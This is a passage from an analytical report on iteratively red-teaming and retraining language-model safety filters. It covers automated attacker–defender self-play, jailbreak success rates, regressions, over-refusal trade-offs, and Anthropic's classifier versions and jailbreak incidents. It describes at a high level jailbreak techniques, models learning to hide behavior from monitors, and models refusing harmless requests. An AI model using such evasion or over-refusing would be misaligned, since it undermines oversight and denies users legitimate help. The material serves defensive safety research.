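Automated attackers can run far more rounds than people can. In most of the recent work that uses them, researchers train the generator to refuse harmful requests, rather than a separate filter. This lowers p, the generator's harmful rate, in the residual-rate formula, instead of f, the filter's false negative rate. But the procedure is still to find failures, train on them and search again, and it can stall for the same reasons.

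Earlier automated loops, such as MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming), mostly used attackers that were partly fixed or learned offline, according to *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026). Newer methods train both the attacker and the defender continuously. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. It rewrites a request to make it harder to recognize as harmful or harmless, then answers the rewritten request as the defender. A second model judges the result, and the defender loses points for refusing harmless requests as well as for answering harmful ones. MAGIC uses separate models for the two roles and trains them in turn.

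Liu and colleagues found that models learn narrowly against a fixed opponent. When they trained an attacker against an unchanging defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A defender trained on a fixed set of attacks became nearly perfect against those attacks but did worse on others. On WildJailbreak, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the original version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play to 37.2%.

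MAGIC's own comparison of frozen and adaptive attackers gives a less clear answer. The defender gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests when its attacker was frozen, compared with 19.8% when the attacker kept learning. But with the frozen attacker it answered only 81% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 95% with the adaptive one. In this experiment, an adaptive attacker seems to have helped the defender avoid needless refusals more than resist attacks.

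Both papers contain a theorem that the defender is safe against every prompt if training reaches an equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. This is because the defender can always refuse, and the judge counts a refusal as safe, so a defender that gives the best possible response to every prompt never scores worse than it would by refusing.

However, the theorem assumes a defender that already responds as well as possible to every prompt, which is most of what a developer wants to achieve, and it doesn't show that training will produce one. It also assumes the judge's verdicts are correct. Wen and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues' theorem limits only the average score for each prompt, so good answers could offset an occasional harmful one. Their own version covers every answer the defender might give, which matters when the aim is to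 eliminate rare failures, but they acknowledge that finding the exact equilibrium is generally infeasible for a language model.

In practice, training can stabilize far from that equilibrium. Wen and colleagues matched attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, then more slowly as the defender adapted, and the contest stabilized. They then tested the trained defender against other automated attack programs. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each program succeeded for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

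| Attack program | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | After MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| X-Teaming (conversations over several turns) | 94.9% | 89.9% | 85.4% |

On one fixed set of disguised requests, MAGIC cut harmful answers from 36.5% to 2.3%, a 16-fold improvement. Against programs that search for a weakness, the improvement was between 1.1-fold and 3.9-fold. The contest had stabilized because MAGIC's own attacker had stopped finding new attacks, while other attackers could still find many. X-Teaming's figure is high partly because an attack counts as successful if any of ten strategies works. Its success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

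Even for a single method, results vary between research groups. Wen and colleagues report that X-Teaming succeeded 90% of the time after Self-RedTeam training, while Liu and colleagues report 80% on the same base model.

### Ten rounds of automated attacks

In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) give the most detailed record of successive rounds. In each round, they used several attack programs to make about 228,000 attempts to get harmful answers to 100 training requests. They kept the attacks that worked and trained the model to respond to each one as a frozen copy of itself would respond to the plain request, usually with a refusal. Then they repeated the process on the new model.

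They tested the models on 100 different harmful requests. They made more than 3,000 attempts at each request and counted it as broken if any attempt produced a harmful answer. They ran five rounds on Qwen2.5-14B and ten on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The table shows only the rounds after which they ran the full test.

| Rounds completed | Llama: successful training attacks | Llama: test requests broken | Qwen: successful training attacks | Qwen: test requests broken |
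|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,566 | 100 | 32,894 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,856 | 93 | 2,986 | 90 |
| 3 | 88 | 34 | 66 | 22 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | – | 14 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | – | – |
| 9 | 2 | 14 | – | – |
| 10 | – | 16 | – | – |

The first round eliminated more than 90% of the successful training attacks on both models but barely changed the number of broken test requests, because a request counts as broken if even one attempt succeeds. If an attack on a request works once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts will break that request about 95% of the time, so attacks have to become very rare before the score changes much.

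After that, the number of broken requests fell quickly and then more slowly. For Qwen, rounds two and three cut it by 76%, and rounds four and five cut the remainder by 36%. For Llama, the number fell until round seven and then rose from 8 to 16. Most of the rise came from undisguised harmful requests, each repeated 1,000 times. After seven rounds, 5 of the 100 requests produced a harmful answer at least once, and after ten rounds 15 did.

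With one training run and 100 test requests, some of that rise could be luck. The researchers also chose round seven as their headline result because it had the lowest score, which makes a later rise more likely. Still, it is plausible that progress stopped there because the last three rounds had only one, two and two successful attacks to train on. This is close to what the Alignment Research Center had warned about, that a red team might stop finding failures while some still existed.

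After nine rounds, the loop's own search broke only 2 of the 100 training requests in 228,000 attempts, but the test still broke 14 of the other 100 requests. Part of this gap arose because the test repeated each plain request 1,000 times, while the training search repeated each one only 256 times. The rest presumably arose because the model had practiced on the training requests but not on the others.

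The earlier rounds give more reason to hope that a developer needs only a few failures. Rounds six and seven on Llama used 25 and 13 successful attacks, and the number of broken test requests fell from 23 to 8. These few dozen examples seem to have fixed weaknesses on other requests, as one would hope if failures come in groups. But Llama also became more likely to refuse harmless requests over the ten rounds, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

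This test used new requests but mostly the same attack programs as the training. Four of the training programs broke no requests, and a fifth broke 3 of 100. In a separate check, Akhondzadeh and colleagues supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The seven-round Llama model did worse here, continuing harmfully 13% of the time when given 16 tokens. The check used 30 requests that the original model had been willing to answer, so they may have been unusually difficult.

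### More varied attacks and larger models

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training often fails because it concentrates on the worst version of a few prompts and neglects the many natural ways to ask for the same thing. For example, a model may resist an elaborate attack but comply with the same request in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a type of language model that can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts that might produce it. They combine these prompts with small changes to the internal representation of the text in the model being trained, chosen to make a harmful answer more likely.

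Separate experiments on Llama-3-8B tested each half of the method. One test attack randomly changed the text of a request, and the other used varied natural prompts.

| Training | Success of random text changes | Success of varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 99% | 98% |
| Internal disturbances only | 0% | 88% |
| Varied prompts only | 88% | 23% |
| Both | 0% | 32% |

Each half mostly stopped the attack that resembled it and did little against the other attack. A developer who tested only with random text changes would have thought the internal disturbances had solved the problem.

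Variety also mattered within one kind of attack. When the researchers increased the number of different training prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of the varied-prompt attack fell from 54% to 22%. But the prompts had to be effective. Training on 16 ineffective prompts per request left the success rate at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one. The test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts, so these figures show progress against a familiar attacker.

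Hu and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeded. With their method, attacks broke 36% of requests for Llama and 18% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 77% and 75% for the best earlier defenses they tested. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later attacked the same released models and broke 47% and 44% of requests. Nearly all of the increase came from one attack program, PAIR. It had never succeeded against the Qwen model in the original test, but the later team's more effective version succeeded on 35% of requests.

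Akhondzadeh and colleagues then ran two rounds of their own loop on that Qwen model, and the share of broken requests fell from 44% to 13% and then to 1%. That is the lowest figure in any of these experiments for a model that still answered a substantial share of harmless requests. They reached it by combining two training methods that had found different weaknesses. However, the final model answered only 35% of the harmless requests in one test that used requests chosen to look suspicious.

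The evidence on model size is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and self-play improved their scores for refusing harmful requests by an average of 33%, 40% and 45%. But against X-Teaming's longer conversations, the smallest model's failures fell most, by about 30%, compared with 9% and 13% for the larger two. A larger model probably learns more from each failure, but that doesn't help with kinds of attack not included in training.

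### Attack success and the residual rate

These experiments measure how quickly a model or filter improves against a particular tester. A developer can't use their attack scores to calculate how many harmful outputs ordinary users will receive.

With the final Llama model of Akhondzadeh and colleagues, 15 of 100 plain harmful requests produced at least one harmful answer in 1,000 tries each. That score is compatible with very different shares of harmful answers. If each of the 15 requests produced only one, then 15 of the 100,000 answers were harmful, or about 1 in 6,700. If each produced one on every try, the share was 15%.

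A developer would also need to know how often users make such requests. If 1 request in 1,000 were of this kind and the others were all harmless, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1 in 6.7 million to 1 in 6,700. The human experiments don't measure this frequency either. In Dinan's test data, the researchers set the share of offensive messages at 1 in 10, and the attacks came from people rewarded for finding whatever the filter missed.

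## Failures that new rounds introduce

Retraining a filter can introduce failures that its previous version didn't have. Most of the failures that survived Redwood's three rounds were old, but other experiments have produced many new ones. In some new failures, the filter blocks harmless outputs, which mostly makes the system less useful. In others, it lets through harmful outputs that an earlier version would have caught. If the developer also trains the generator against the filter, the outputs that the filter misses can become more common.

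### Harmless requests that look harmful

Harmful training examples often share features that have nothing to do with harm. If most examples containing "blow up" are about explosives, a model may learn to react to the phrase. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a model on refusals of harmful requests, and it then declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. They trained language models to refuse rather than training separate filters, but a classifier can learn the same shortcut.

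Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of harmful requests. In one version, the model learned to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal. In another, it learned to give only a reason for refusing, such as that the act is illegal and dangerous.

| Harmful training examples | Stock refusals: harmful requests answered | Stock refusals: harmless requests answered | Reasons only: harmful requests answered | Reasons only: harmless requests answered |
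|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% | 2% | 71% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% | 3% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% | 2% | 70% |

With stock refusals, going from 256 to 2,048 examples cut harmful answers by only 2 percentage points but cut answers to harmless requests by 32. When the refusals gave reasons, Llama answered almost as many harmless requests after the extra examples as before, though Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 65% to 54%. These figures overstate what ordinary users would notice, because the test's harmless questions are all worded to sound harmful, and Kim and Kim counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

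*OPIUM* (2026) measures a similar trade-off without retraining. Shifting the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B toward refusal cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless prompts that got full answers also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. A refined version of the method raised full answers to 61.3%, but 27.5% of harmful requests succeeded, so most of the safety gain was lost.

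Well-chosen harmless training examples can reduce over-blocking with much less data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes extracting the innocent-looking parts of harmful requests and using them to build such examples. Using 248 of them to train Llama 2 kept refusals of harmless requests much lower than using about 22,000 ordinary instructions did. When retraining the filter, this would mean pairing each new group of failures with harmless outputs on the same subject.

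Retraining a filter only on examples that the previous version handled poorly can make it miss more harmful requests and block more harmless ones than retraining on a mix that includes easy examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six rounds of retraining a filter at the security company Sangfor. In the round on requests for help with gambling, a filter trained using only the new examples that the previous version had misclassified or classified with low confidence caught 89.9% of harmful requests and blocked 8.8% of harmless ones. When the training data also included some of the examples that the previous version had classified correctly with high confidence, with the harmless ones sampled at a higher rate, the filter caught 98.9% of harmful requests and blocked 1.5% of harmless ones.

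OpenAI has tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can. The reward for a response is

helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can still score well. When asked for the battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound, OpenAI's earlier o3 model gave full specifications. It refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the specifications and suggested safety standards and certified equipment.

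Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. That model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think the extra failures were mild. The reward allows some of these failures because a very helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5.

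Over-blocking normally has little effect on the rate of harmful outputs, but it can raise that rate on particular subjects if the system draws a new answer whenever the filter blocks one. Suppose a retrained filter blocks 99% of harmless answers about explosives and misses 1% of harmful ones, so it accepts 1% of each kind. If 1% of the generator's drafts on the subject are harmful and resampling is unlimited, 1% of delivered answers are harmful, the same as with no filter. With a single draw, the system would refuse 99% of requests and deliver a harmful answer once in 10,000. Capping the number of draws therefore prevents most of these harmful answers, but the system refuses more requests.

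### Updates that undo earlier fixes

A regression is a harmful output that the old filter caught and the new one misses. An update can cause many regressions while improving the average. If a new filter catches 5% of harmful outputs that the old one missed and misses 3% that the old one caught, its detection rate rises by 2 percentage points. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, separate this from forgetting, which is a net loss of accuracy on older data:

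forgetting = newly wrong − newly right

Researchers updated malware detectors every three months on apps from 2017 to 2019. When they trained only on the newest apps, an average update newly missed 3.17% of the malware in the older and current test sets. Training on all the data so far reduced this to 1.16%. Training only on the newest apps, but with a penalty for changing correct verdicts, reduced it to 1.05%. However, staying consistent with the old version can also preserve its mistakes, and this detector caught only 83.7% of malware, compared with 87.1% for the one trained on all the data.

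These detectors missed more than a tenth of all malware, so a more accurate filter would probably regress less often. But far fewer regressions would be enough to stop it from improving. Suppose each round eliminates half of a filter's misses but makes it newly miss 0.1% of harmful outputs. Its false negative rate then can't fall below 0.2%. If 1% of the generator's outputs are harmful and the filter has a 5% false positive rate, the residual rate would level off at about 1 in 47,000.

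Testing an updated filter only on the new attack can miss forgetting. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a small filter on newly detected attacks and then tested it on ordinary prompts, 640 harmful and 314 harmless. Its F1 score on these prompts was 80.0% when they updated all of its parameters and 85.2% when they trained only a small set of added parameters. In the median case, both versions caught every held-out example of the new attack.

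The lower score may mean that full retraining taught the filter to block nearly everything, since the updates contained only attacks. A filter that blocked all 954 prompts would score 80.3%, if harmful prompts are the positive class. Yang and colleagues instead interpret the lower score as forgetting. They also trained one filter on ten types of attack in sequence, testing each type only right after training on it. They concluded that the filter could still catch the earlier types, but the experiment doesn't show what it still caught at the end.

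Training without any harmful examples can be even worse. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned IBM's Granite Guardian filter on 2,000 harmless instructions. The filter had refused 17 of 20 harmful test prompts before fine-tuning. Afterwards it refused none and produced incoherent text. The test was very small. The retraining loop also always trains on labelled failures, so this result is mainly a warning about adapting a filter to a new subject between rounds.

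A fix can also create a kind of harm that the developer isn't measuring. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to judge whether a question calls for treating demographic groups differently. One question was whether a Catholic diocese may favor Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly answered no but gave a harmless reason. After training, it correctly answered yes but added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding".

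Training raised accuracy from 39% to 68%, but the explanations became more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test questions, including 160 where the original explanation had been harmless. Similar problems appeared in only 2% of the training explanations, which a stronger model had written, so the model mostly didn't copy them from there. A developer who checked only the yes-or-no answers would have seen the accuracy gain and missed the new harm.

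To repair this, Pan and colleagues had the stronger model write safer explanations for the flagged cases and trained on them together with the original data. The number of worsened explanations fell from 435 to 119, and accuracy didn't drop. By their description, though, the repair used flagged questions from the same test set that produced the count, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller. They also tried to prevent the problem with stricter safety instructions from the start, which left 182 worsened explanations before any repair, but accuracy on questions where groups should be treated alike fell from 71.6% to 59.6%.

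### Replaying old data and testing for regressions

The usual remedy is to replay old data by including it in every new round. Ming and colleagues train each version of their filter from the same base model, using the examples kept from every round so far. After the first round, the filter had an F1 score of 96.7 out of 100 on harmful requests disguised in classical Chinese. Five rounds later, it scored 96.2. Its scores on six general safety tests also changed little overall.

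They also run fixed regression tests before release. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may fall by no more than 5 points from the previous version's. The score on a threat could therefore fall 4 points in every round without failing the test. Comparing each new score with the best earlier score on that threat would prevent this slow decline. Even a 5-point drop in one round may be far too large for very rare failures.

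A regression test that covers only known threats can't detect damage to a filter's performance on others. In the fifth round, Ming and colleagues used an extra corrective stage that improved the filter's scores on all five threats it had trained on. The same stage lowered the filter's score on requests disguised as mathematics, which it hadn't yet trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7. That was still slightly better than the previous version's 66.6. In the first round, the corrective stage had raised the score on another threat the filter hadn't trained on.

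*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes leaving the old filters unchanged and training a new one for each new threat. A router sends each input to one of the filters. The old filters keep their ability to detect earlier threats, but the router still needs updating and could start sending familiar threats to the wrong filter. A developer could instead run every filter on every output and block anything that any of them flags. This would preserve every old detection, but false positives would accumulate. Twenty filters that each block a different 1% of harmless outputs would together block 20%.

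### Failures that graders never see

Developers often use the current filter to choose which outputs to label, and this can hide the harmful outputs it misses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs resemble the training data and the filter flags them, but it classifies the other 100 as harmless. If graders check only flagged outputs, they never see those 100, so the filter appears to catch all the harmful outputs even though it misses 10% of them. Checking only accepted outputs can reveal the missed harm, but not which harmless outputs the filter blocks.

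Statisticians can correct for uneven selection by weighting each labelled output by the inverse of its probability of being selected, but this method cannot account for outputs that had no chance of being selected.

Ming and colleagues saw this problem when they tested AdaptiveGuard on their own threats. AdaptiveGuard retrains only after a detector flags unusual inputs. Misinformation about territorial sovereignty reads like ordinary text, so the detector never flagged it and the filter never trained on it. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on this threat was 18.8, while Sangfor's filter scored 99.0 after a round devoted to it. The comparison comes from the developers of Sangfor's filter, but AdaptiveGuard's failure follows directly from its design.

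Sangfor's system searches for new kinds of content by measuring how far each conversation's meaning is from the training data. It groups the unusual conversations and sends a group to human reviewers once it has at least 30 members. This threshold keeps reviewers from wasting time on isolated oddities, but a failure mode that occurs once in a million conversations would reach it only after about 30 million. Customers and internal testers can report such failures sooner.

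The models that write training examples also have weaknesses. Ming and colleagues' system twice failed to defend against an attack in a language with little available training data, because the models generating its examples were weak in that language. The company's security team had to take over.

Biased collection leaves old failures in place while the measured failure rate falls, so they make up a growing share of the failures that remain. It doesn't by itself make a filter worse. A random sample of all outputs gives every failure mode some chance of reaching a grader, but the sample has to be very large to include rare failures.

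### Why training the generator is riskier than resampling

Some new failures come from changing the generator. Resampling can make an output that the filter misses more likely, but only up to a limit. On a given prompt, let g(x) be the probability that the generator writes output x, and let Z be the share of drafts that the filter accepts. If the system redraws until it gets an accepted draft, the same sum as in the residual-rate formula shows that it delivers an accepted output x with probability

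g(x)/Z

If the system redraws until the filter accepts a draft, every accepted output becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/Z, where Z is the fraction of drafts the filter accepts. If the filter accepts 94% of drafts, a harmful output it misses becomes about 6% more likely. If it accepts 2%, that output becomes 50 times as likely. Capping the number of draws makes the increase smaller.

Training the generator to pass the filter has no such limit, because it changes g(x). An output that used to appear once in a billion drafts could become the usual answer. If the reward depends only on whether the filter accepts the output, a generator that always writes one harmful answer that the filter misses gets the same reward as a generator that writes only harmless answers.

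Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. If S(x) is the score of an output and β is the weight of the penalty, ideal training makes the new probability of x proportional to

g(x) × e^(S(x)/β)

When S(x) is only 0 or 1, this ideal result also keeps every increase below 1/Z. Training on a graded score can produce larger increases. With β at 0.0001, an output that scores 0.01 higher than another gains a relative advantage of e^100, or about 10^43. A missed harmful output would therefore dominate if the filter happened to score it as slightly safer than everything else. Real training doesn't reach the ideal result exactly, so the formula shows what the reward favors, not what will certainly happen.

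Training a generator against a filter also makes the filter less useful afterwards. Suppose that 1% of drafts are harmful and the filter misses 1% of those. If training removes only the harmful drafts that the filter catches, about 1 draft in 10,000 is still harmful, and the filter misses all of them. Resampling rejected drafts without training the generator would give the same rate of harmful outputs. If training also makes the missed outputs ten times as common, the rate rises to about 1 in 1,000.

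### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have studied this problem mostly with reward models, which score how good a response is rather than whether it is harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes training generators on one reward model's scores and judging them with a second, "gold" model that represents the true goal. Optimizing too hard against the first model eventually lowers the gold model's scores, an effect called overoptimization.

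Resampling can cause overoptimization too. In best-of-n sampling, the system draws n responses and delivers the one with the highest score. According to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the result stays close to the original generator when n is small, but the risk of exploiting the reward model grows with n. No single response can become more than n times as likely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) gives the usual formula for how far the whole distribution of responses moves, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence:

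log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-n sampling with n = 100, this distance is 3.6. Training can go much further. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that true scores fell sharply once training had moved a generator beyond a distance of about 200, which best-of-n sampling would need roughly 10^87 responses to reach. Distance alone doesn't measure the damage, because in the 2022 experiments best-of-n sampling overoptimized at a shorter distance than training did.

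Wolf and colleagues also tested whether regularly retraining the reward model prevents overoptimization. In each of four rounds, a small generator wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a much larger gold model, standing in for human graders, chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then trained the generator on its scores. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold model's shrank over the rounds. Improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

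Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample, which agrees with the results for malware detectors and Sangfor's filter. Restarting the generator from its original version in every round was the most reliable choice. A generator that continued training from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model.

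Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, helped less than pooling all the data. A bad output then needs an undeserved high score from several models at once, but models with similar training can make the same mistake. With reward models of 70 million parameters, averaging the models from successive rounds worked no better than using only the latest one. With 160 million parameters, by the fourth round ensembles did almost as well as pooling.

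These experiments used small models and measured general quality, so they don't show how often a filter-trained generator would produce rare harmful outputs. They do suggest that average scores are a poor warning sign. Wolf and colleagues found that the full distributions of the two models' scores could move apart again as training continued, in ways that the averages didn't show. A failure that appears once in 100,000 outputs would barely change the average.

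### Keeping one detector out of training

Training a model against a monitor can also teach the model to hide the behavior that the monitor is meant to detect. Developers can't tell from the monitor's scores whether the model has really improved or is hiding the behavior, so they need a grader or detector whose outputs weren't used to train the model.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the model that wrote the safer explanations also judged which explanations had become more harmful. The final results were nearly the same when the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge instead, which makes the repair more credible. But the two models could still share a blind spot, so people should also check a random sample.

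A held-out detector gradually loses its independence as the developer acts on its results. If the developer trains ten generators and releases the one the detector rates safest, that choice already optimizes slightly against the detector, though only as much as picking one of ten allows. If the developer then trains the generator on failures the detector found, the detector is no longer held out for those failures.

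A detector held back from training can still be used to reject drafts in the deployed system, because resampling raises the probability of an output the detector misses by at most a factor of 1/Z, where Z is the probability that a draft is accepted. Every delivered output will already have passed that detector, so the developer would need a different grader to measure how often delivered outputs are harmful.

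## What deployed filters and models show

Companies that run filters on live systems can measure what laboratory experiments can't, such as how much real traffic a filter blocks and how often ordinary users get a harmful answer, but they choose which measurements to publish. Two of the fullest public records come from Anthropic, which has rebuilt its weapons filters several times, and OpenAI, which measured the same kinds of misbehavior in four successive versions of a ChatGPT model.

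### Four versions of Anthropic's weapons filters

Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what a model may help with. For instance, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Cunningham and colleagues later rebuilt the filters.

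According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first practical version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. As at Redwood, ordinary training produced a large reduction before later rounds of attack and repair. Anthropic then invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject, and they found one.

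Further testing exposed a more general weakness. One filter read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer, and attackers could produce exchanges in which neither part looked harmful by itself. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in their January 2026 system by having a single filter read the prompt and answer together. Their existing prompt filter worked well on whole exchanges without special training. Dinan's team had made a similar fix by showing its filter the earlier conversation.

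Reading whole exchanges increased computation by half. To reduce this, the researchers added a first filter that needed less computation, checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the stronger filter. They later replaced the first filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to the generator's internal activity as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses what the generator has already computed. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate filter's.

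The table compares the four versions and shows how much computation each uses relative to the oldest design. A serious break is an attack that got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions, and a full break got them to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious breaks | Full breaks | Live traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
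| Whole exchange judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap filter first | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Internal probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Serious breaks fell from about 1 in 53,000 attempts on the oldest version to 1 in 198,000 on the newest. That is a 3.7-fold improvement, but the oldest version had only 13 breaks and the newest had one. If the two had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 15% chance of the newest having at most one of the 14 breaks. The test questions, the payments to attackers and the model behind the filter also changed between versions. The evidence that the filter now needs less computing power is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

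Successful attacks also made the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two of them to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Someone who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor instructions. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce the quality of answers less.

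### Better information instead of more examples

The researchers trained new filters along the way, but they mainly changed what information the filter received and how the parts worked together, so these versions aren't simply rounds of finding failures and retraining. Attacks on the first version were useful mainly because they showed that the filter lacked information that extra training examples couldn't supply.

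The probe experiments suggest something similar. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that using more didn't improve it, but combining it with a separate small filter did. On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work wasn't in the training data, the two together did much better than either alone, and better than a pair of ordinary filters that used more compute.

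The combination worked because the errors of the probe and the filter were more independent than those of two ordinary filters. The researchers chose the weight of each part using the same exchanges they tested on, which slightly inflates the result. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably didn't matter much.

A probe has to match the model whose internal activity it reads. The final system's probe read Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a new generator would need a new probe, and some of the testing would have to start again.

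### What a 0.05% refusal rate leaves out

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, on which Anthropic ran the final system in the background. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But the researchers also rebuilt the older design for comparison, and that version refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new design, such as how the researchers set the threshold.

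The flag rate also doesn't show how many harmful answers the filter missed. At a rate of 0.05%, the filter flags 500 of every million exchanges. Suppose 10 of the million contain harmful answers. The 500 flags could include nine of those 10 and 491 false alarms, or only one of them and 499 false alarms. The filter would miss one harmful answer in the first case and nine in the second.

Neither Anthropic publication reports a search of the 999,500 exchanges that the filter would accept, and the success rate of paid attackers is not a substitute for such a search.

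### Attackers with more time and better tools

Anthropic's paid attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a full break. Ten people working full-time would match that in about a month. That much work is enough to discourage casual misuse, but a well-funded group could easily do more.

The previous version shows why the choice of testers matters. Attackers in the bounty program made 569,000 attempts without finding a full break. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty programs found no universal jailbreaks in either that version or the final one.

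Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how an American and a British government body tested several iterations of the company's filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Their findings helped Anthropic strengthen the filters.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests other companies' systems. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) summarizes AISI's December 2025 trends report. Safeguards had improved, but AISI could still bypass them in every system it tested, and protection varied between companies. Two months later, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

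A safeguard that takes a skilled person 30 hours to break is a real obstacle. But once someone has written a program that does the same work, the next attacker doesn't need the skill and only has to pay to run the program. Protection can therefore drop abruptly, even after a long period in which safeguards took people more and more hours to break.

### From one jailbreak to a pause on releases

In 2026 Anthropic had to repair a filter publicly. In April it announced the model Claude Mythos but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. In June it released a restricted version, Claude Fable 5. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) describes safeguards that block answers in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

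A jailbreak soon led the US government to impose export controls. Anthropic described it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and still maintained that nobody had found a universal one. The distinction reasonably measures how widely a filter fails, but one narrow failure was enough to take the model off the market.

Fable 5 returned at the start of July with a new filter. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the filter blocks the technique that led to the export controls "in over 99% of cases". This is close to one round of the loop, since somebody found a failure mode and within weeks the company had a filter that caught nearly all of it.

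Removing 99% of a failure mode is excellent for ordinary use, but an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would still get through at least once 63% of the time. The company could make this harder by closing accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. The 99% figure also covers only the known technique, so it doesn't show how the new filter handles variations nobody had tried yet.

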